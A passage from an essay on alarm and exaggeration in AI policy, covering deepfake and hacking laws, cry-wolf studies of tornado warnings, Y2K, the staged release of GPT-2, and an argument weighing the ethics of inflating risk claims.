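| AB 2655 | September 2024 | Federal judge | Under 11 months |

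Broad definitions helped the hacking law survive but led a court to strike down AB 2839. When a law restricts political speech, American judges ask whether a narrower law would achieve the same purpose, so every harmless joke the law covers counts against it. Nobody had to show that the hacking law was narrow enough, and its vagueness mostly gave prosecutors more discretion.

How long a misleading framing stays in a statute also depends on who can challenge it in court. Kohls could sue before anyone had enforced AB 2839 against him because the threat to his speech was enough to give him standing. Computer users generally couldn't contest the wording of the hacking law until they were prosecuted or sued. Most federal defendants plead guilty, so few prosecutions test what a phrase means. Private lawsuits produced more rulings on the hacking law, but appeals courts disagreed for years before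 the Supreme Court took a case.

Some laws last because people find them useful. The hacking law let prosecutors add a charge to a weak case, and companies could use its civil claim against rivals and former employees, as Amazon tried to do with Perplexity. Hackers had little support in Congress. NSDD-145 came out of the same scare, but it mainly benefited a single agency, and the losers included businesses and a powerful committee chairman. The deepfake laws protected sitting politicians, who might have defended them for decades, but the laws' opponents included satirists who had lawyers and one of the richest men in the world.

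Sunset clauses are supposed to force a correction when nobody has a strong reason to ask for one. The hacking law and the AI personhood laws have no sunset clauses. But a sunset clause works only if legislators review the evidence before the law expires. California's first law on election deepfakes, passed in 2019, was due to expire in 2023. Legislators extended it to 2027 and then added the broader laws of 2024. In 2006, five years after the attacks that prompted the Patriot Act, Congress made 14 of the act's 16 expiring provisions permanent.

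The timing of a review can also mislead. A legislature that reviewed its deepfake law in early 2025, using the 2024 studies, might reasonably have repealed it a year before the advertisements appeared. If it had reviewed the law after every general election, it would have seen both the false alarm and the later change.

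## What exaggeration costs in trust and whether it can be justified

Legislators who passed deepfake laws in 2024 and then saw few harmful deepfakes that year might reasonably take the next warning about AI less seriously. Psychologists and disaster researchers have found, mostly by studying natural hazards, that people forgive false alarms more readily than the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", though only up to a point. People who dislike alarming claims about AI often assume that the public will stop listening, as the villagers did.

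### False alarms

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, did the founding laboratory work on false alarms, described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He warned volunteers that they were about to get a painful shock, then cancelled it. In one set-up, a series of warnings ran for three minutes before the shock was due, and volunteers could protect themselves at any time. Most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

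A volunteer in a laboratory has little information besides the alarm, whereas someone under a tornado warning can look out of the window or ring a neighbour. Tornadoes are also a good test because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

The strongest evidence for the fable comes from Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that prove false. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), a tornado's expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and its expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes, because the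 extra false alarms would cancel the benefit.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of the event what they had done. The odds of taking protective action were about 2 percent lower for each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio. But residents hardly seemed to know how often the warnings were wrong. Nearly 65 percent rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a 10-point scale, although the true ratio in most areas was above half. It is odd for people to be worn down by false alarms they haven't noticed, and Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

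A later, larger study did not find the effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) analysed four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About 30 percent of them lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. The actual share of warnings that were false did not predict whether people took shelter, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to do so.

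False alarms probably reduce the response to later warnings, but not reliably, and much less than the fable suggests. The effect may depend partly on whether people understand why the alarm was false. In October 2024 Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. In a survey of 1,043 people soon afterwards, Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, found that most were still willing to follow the alerts.

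False alarms did erode trust in Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington state. The town's siren falsely reported a dam failure in July 2020, and seven more false alarms followed in under four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site after each alarm and nobody else came. Residents knew that faulty equipment kept causing the false alarms, which gave them good reason to stop trusting it.

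Admitting uncertainty can make warnings more effective. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, with advice from a computer. They followed the advice less when 68 percent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64 percent were, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Cutting false alarms slightly below the usual level made no significant difference, but volunteers who were told the probability of a freeze followed the advice more and made better decisions.

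All these warnings were honest, so the studies can't show what happens when someone exaggerates on purpose. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35 percent described one issued without just cause. Some of the second group talked about being lied to. If journalists caught a campaigner inflating a number, the warning would fall into the second category, and the campaigner would probably lose more trust than a forecaster who made an honest mistake.

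Tornado warnings also expire within the hour, whereas many warnings about AI have no date. Nobody can show that an undated warning was wrong, which protects the speaker but keeps listeners from learning that the speaker is reliable.

A false alarm can do some good. In 1990 Iben Browning, a business consultant, used a theory about the moon's pull and the tides to give even odds of a major earthquake in the central United States on 3 December. No such earthquake occurred, but Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* credits him with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them. The region does lie on a dangerous fault zone, so people who bolted down their water heaters because of his forecast were safer, even though his reasoning was bad.

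### Scientists who take sides

Many scientists worry that they'll lose credibility if they recommend any policy. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in an experiment published in 2017. They showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts by him. The mildest post reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million, and the stronger ones called for action or for particular policies.

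Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. It held up even when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants. Conservatives trusted him less whatever he posted. One of Kotcher's co-authors points out in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that the posts were easy to ignore and not openly partisan, and that Wilson was an older white man who looked the way people expect a scientist to look.

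Later studies have mostly found the same, with exceptions that depend on the subject. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) surveyed 2,453 Americans about scientists who recommended solutions to four problems. In their corrected figures, a controversial proposal lowered the scientist's credibility when the subject was flu, raised it when the subject was severe weather, and made no difference when it was climate change. In *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) report a small benefit among 1,000 Dutch respondents. A review described in Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* found no consistent effect.

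These results are reassuring for a computer scientist who wants to testify in favour of an AI safety bill. They don't justify exaggeration, because Wilson's facts were true. If anything, they weaken the case for it, since a scientist who can openly ask for a law without losing credibility has less need to inflate the danger and hope legislators decide for themselves that a law is needed.

The case that inflated claims damage trust rests more on argument than on measurement. *Below the Surface* (2026) contends that science damages itself by announcing cures and revolutions that never arrive, and that the disappointment extends to science as a whole. If that is right, one person's exaggeration also harms colleagues who were careful.

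### When prevention makes a warning look false

A successful warning can be hard to distinguish from an unnecessary one. In June 2026 officials in Wellington, New Zealand, evacuated hundreds of people before a forecast of powerful waves. One buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres, but damage on shore was limited, and people asked whether the authorities had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, recommend public reviews after such events, as California already requires. *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate‐Informed Early Warning* describes the same difficulty with disease. If officials prevent an outbreak, people don't see one and may doubt the next warning.

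The year 2000 computer bug is the best-known example. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so 2000 would be 00. A bank's computer calculating five years' interest on a loan from 1995 might subtract 95 from 00 and get minus 95 years. From 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager and others warned that such errors could stop payrolls, power stations and telephone networks. Some popular accounts went further and predicted that planes would fall from the sky. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, about $100 billion in the United States alone by the Commerce Department's estimate, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

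Many people concluded that the Y2K bug had been a hoax, or a way for consultants to make money. This annoyed the engineers who had done the work, since they had found and fixed many real faults. A few that they missed show what such faults could do. In the last days of 1999, card terminals in thousands of British shops stopped working because their software looked a few days ahead, into 2000. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of about 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

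But the sceptics had a better argument than the quiet New Year. The economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that countries and organisations that had done little also had few problems. Italy and Russia started late and spent much less than the United States, and many small businesses did nothing. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, the places that did little should have had one. Quiggin thought many organisations could have waited and fixed what broke.

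That comparison is the right kind of evidence, but it is imperfect because the countries that spent less tended to rely less on computers and could install software that American companies had already corrected. A failure is also less serious for a corner shop, which can write out receipts by hand for a day, than for a bank that loses track of a million accounts. Repairing the banks, payrolls and hospitals was probably worth the money, but much of the checking of lifts, toasters and office equipment probably was not. The warnings correctly identified the cause of the danger, but the popular versions greatly exaggerated its size.

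The year 2000 bug helps AI campaigners' case less than they sometimes suppose. "Nothing happened because people listened" is a good defence of a warning only if someone can point to the faults that people fixed, or to a comparable place where people ignored the warning and suffered.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any piece of text it was given, often fluently. The best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns, which OpenAI labelled as the best of ten attempts. The company normally published its models, but this time it released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

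Headlines about GPT-2 were less careful than OpenAI's own warnings, which were about spam and fake news. Wired called the model "too dangerous to make public", and the British newspaper Metro described an artificial intelligence "so powerful it must be kept locked up for the good of humanity". A Metro reader could easily have imagined an AI that might turn on people. OpenAI was partly responsible, because it had shown the model to reporters beforehand and could have guessed how they would cover something kept secret. Many researchers accused it of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check its claims without the model.

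OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In August, two recent master's graduates from Brown University also published their own copy of the full-sized model, made using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original on 5 November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The defence that a warning averted the harm is weak here. Anyone who wanted to misuse the full model could have downloaded the copy from August or the original from November, and no wave of fake news followed. The delay may have given researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text, but it probably prevented little harm.

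OpenAI's own statement was fair in 2019 by the standard for forecasts used earlier, because it gave reasons and admitted doubt. Within a few years, much more capable models did produce the harms it listed. GPT-2 itself now looks harmless. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained a model of about the same size for $672.

People who distrust AI companies still bring up GPT-2, usually by saying that OpenAI called it too dangerous to release. That phrase came from headline writers and leaves out OpenAI's hedges. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so critics can use the episode against his later warnings too. Researchers who study how to publish risky work instead cite it favorably, as an early attempt to release a model in stages and watch for problems. Both groups have a point, but people will probably remember "too dangerous to release" longer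 because it is shorter and funnier.

It is unclear whether the GPT-2 episode much reduced trust in anyone. Nobody has shown, for instance, that it made people more willing to believe President Trump when he called AI's dangers a hoax. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 don't settle whether exaggeration reduces trust more generally. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly. But people may distrust a company because it exaggerates the danger, ignores it, or has a chief executive they dislike. A useful survey would ask about company heads, academics and campaigners separately, and would question the same people again after a forecast with a set date had failed. The closest evidence is Johanna's experiment, in which readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, but it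 measured only belief in one article on one day.

### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

The most quoted statement on whether a scientist may exaggerate came from Stephen Schneider, an American climate scientist, in *Discover* magazine in October 1989. Schneider said that scientists are ethically bound to tell the whole truth, with all the doubts and caveats. But he said they are also human beings who want a better world, which in his case meant reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. He argued that this required public support, which in turn required media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make "little mention of any doubts we might have".

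He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said each scientist must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". He added, "I hope that means being both."

Critics have often quoted the passage without that last sentence, which makes it read as a confession that climate scientists lie for the cause. Schneider objected to this for the rest of his life. He was describing a pressure that anyone given twenty seconds on television would recognise. He later explained that he dealt with it by looking for metaphors that conveyed both urgency and uncertainty, and by writing longer articles and books that included the caveats.

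The criticism of him was partly fair, though. Even in the full passage, he treats honesty as something to balance against effectiveness, and says "we have to" about leaving out doubts. Hoping to be both honest and effective doesn't tell a scientist what to do when the two conflict. They may also conflict less often than he assumed. In the road-salting experiment, stating the uncertainty made the advice more effective, and in some of the framing experiments, specific, accurate messages could move opinion.

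### An invented calculation

Exaggeration is easiest to justify by its consequences. If a somewhat inflated claim gets a life-saving law passed, and the accurate claim would have gone unread, then insisting on accuracy would lead to more deaths. Anyone who accepts this argument still has to consider what happens if people discover the exaggeration.

Suppose an institute finds a fault in the software that sets drug doses in hospitals. A law requiring inspections would save 100 lives. If the institute reports the fault accurately, the law has a 30 percent chance of passing. If it claims that twice as many patients are at risk as really are, more newspapers run the story and the chance rises to 40 percent. The exaggeration would then save 10 more lives on average.

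There is also a 5 percent chance that a journalist exposes the false number, too late to affect this law, and ministers stop listening to the institute. Its future warnings would otherwise have saved 300 lives, so the expected loss is 5 percent of 300, or 15 lives.

| Chance of exposure | Lives gained through attention | Lives lost through distrust | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10 | 15 | 5 lost |
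| 2 percent | 10 | 6 | 4 saved |

Exaggerating is the wrong choice in the first row and the right one in the second, though only the chance of exposure differs. It is the better choice only when that chance is below about 3.3 percent. No press officer can tell a 2 percent chance of exposure from a 5 percent one, so in practice the calculation will tend to support whatever the institute already wanted to do.

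The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that people who deceive for a good cause tend to overrate the good they will do and underrate both the chance of discovery and the damage to trust. The sum above also includes only the institute's own credibility. If exposure makes ministers doubt every other group that tests medical software, the loss is larger, and those groups never agreed to take the risk. If there are twenty such groups, the one least careful about exposure will exaggerate first.

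People who fear extinction from AI still have reason to protect their credibility. They mostly expect to need governments' attention for years, as models change and rules need revising, and a misleading claim exposed in the first year would hurt them in all the later ones. Someone who is sure that the danger is real and close might see no reason to save any credibility, since there will be no later warnings if everyone dies. But anyone with a large enough fear could reason the same way, and a person equally sure that regulation will hand the world to a dictatorship could use the argument to justify lying to oppose regulation.

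### Deception and consent

Some people object to exaggeration even when nobody will ever find out. Misleading someone means steering them with a false belief when one could have given them reasons, and a good outcome doesn't obviously cancel that wrong. Bok's test was whether the deceiver could defend the practice publicly to reasonable people, including those deceived. If a weather service announced that it would overstate every storm by half for the public's good, listeners would reduce its forecasts by a third, and the policy would achieve nothing. They would also discount honest forecasters, who would then be tempted to exaggerate so that listeners would arrive at the right estimate.

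That temptation is the basis of the most interesting defence of exaggeration. Suppose people discount warnings about AI because they sound like films, so that when a researcher puts the risk at 10 percent, they believe it is 2 percent. If the researcher says 50 percent and they end up believing 10, the false statement has produced a true belief. The definition used so far is based on what a typical audience comes to believe, so this framing might not even count as misleading. But audiences differ. A legislator's adviser may take the 50 percent literally and plan emergency powers around it, and critics can later find the number on the record. The researcher could also say 10 percent and explain why the risk is more realistic than a film plot.

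The democratic objection is that exaggeration takes decisions away from voters. An engineer may know better than the voters how likely a dosing error is, but she doesn't know better how much they should pay to prevent it, or whether they would rather spend the money on ambulances. If she doubles the probability she reports to get the answer she wants, she makes that choice for them while letting them think they made it themselves.

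Defenders of exaggeration reply that voters rarely get to weigh sober evidence anyway. Companies advertise, opponents of SB 1047 told founders that they could go to jail, and a scientist who keeps to the caveats may leave the debate to people with fewer scruples. This is a strong argument against relying on accuracy alone, and it supports speaking more often, more vividly and with better stories. It gives much less support to false numbers, because the public has few ways to correct a company's claims except to compare them with those of someone it can trust.

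The speaker's role matters too. People expect a campaigner to argue one side, as a defence lawyer does, and they discount the campaigner's claims accordingly. A scientist's estimate to a committee is useful only because people don't expect it to be one-sided. A campaigner may fairly leave the other side's best points off a poster, but neither a campaigner nor a scientist may make up figures, such as the number of patients.
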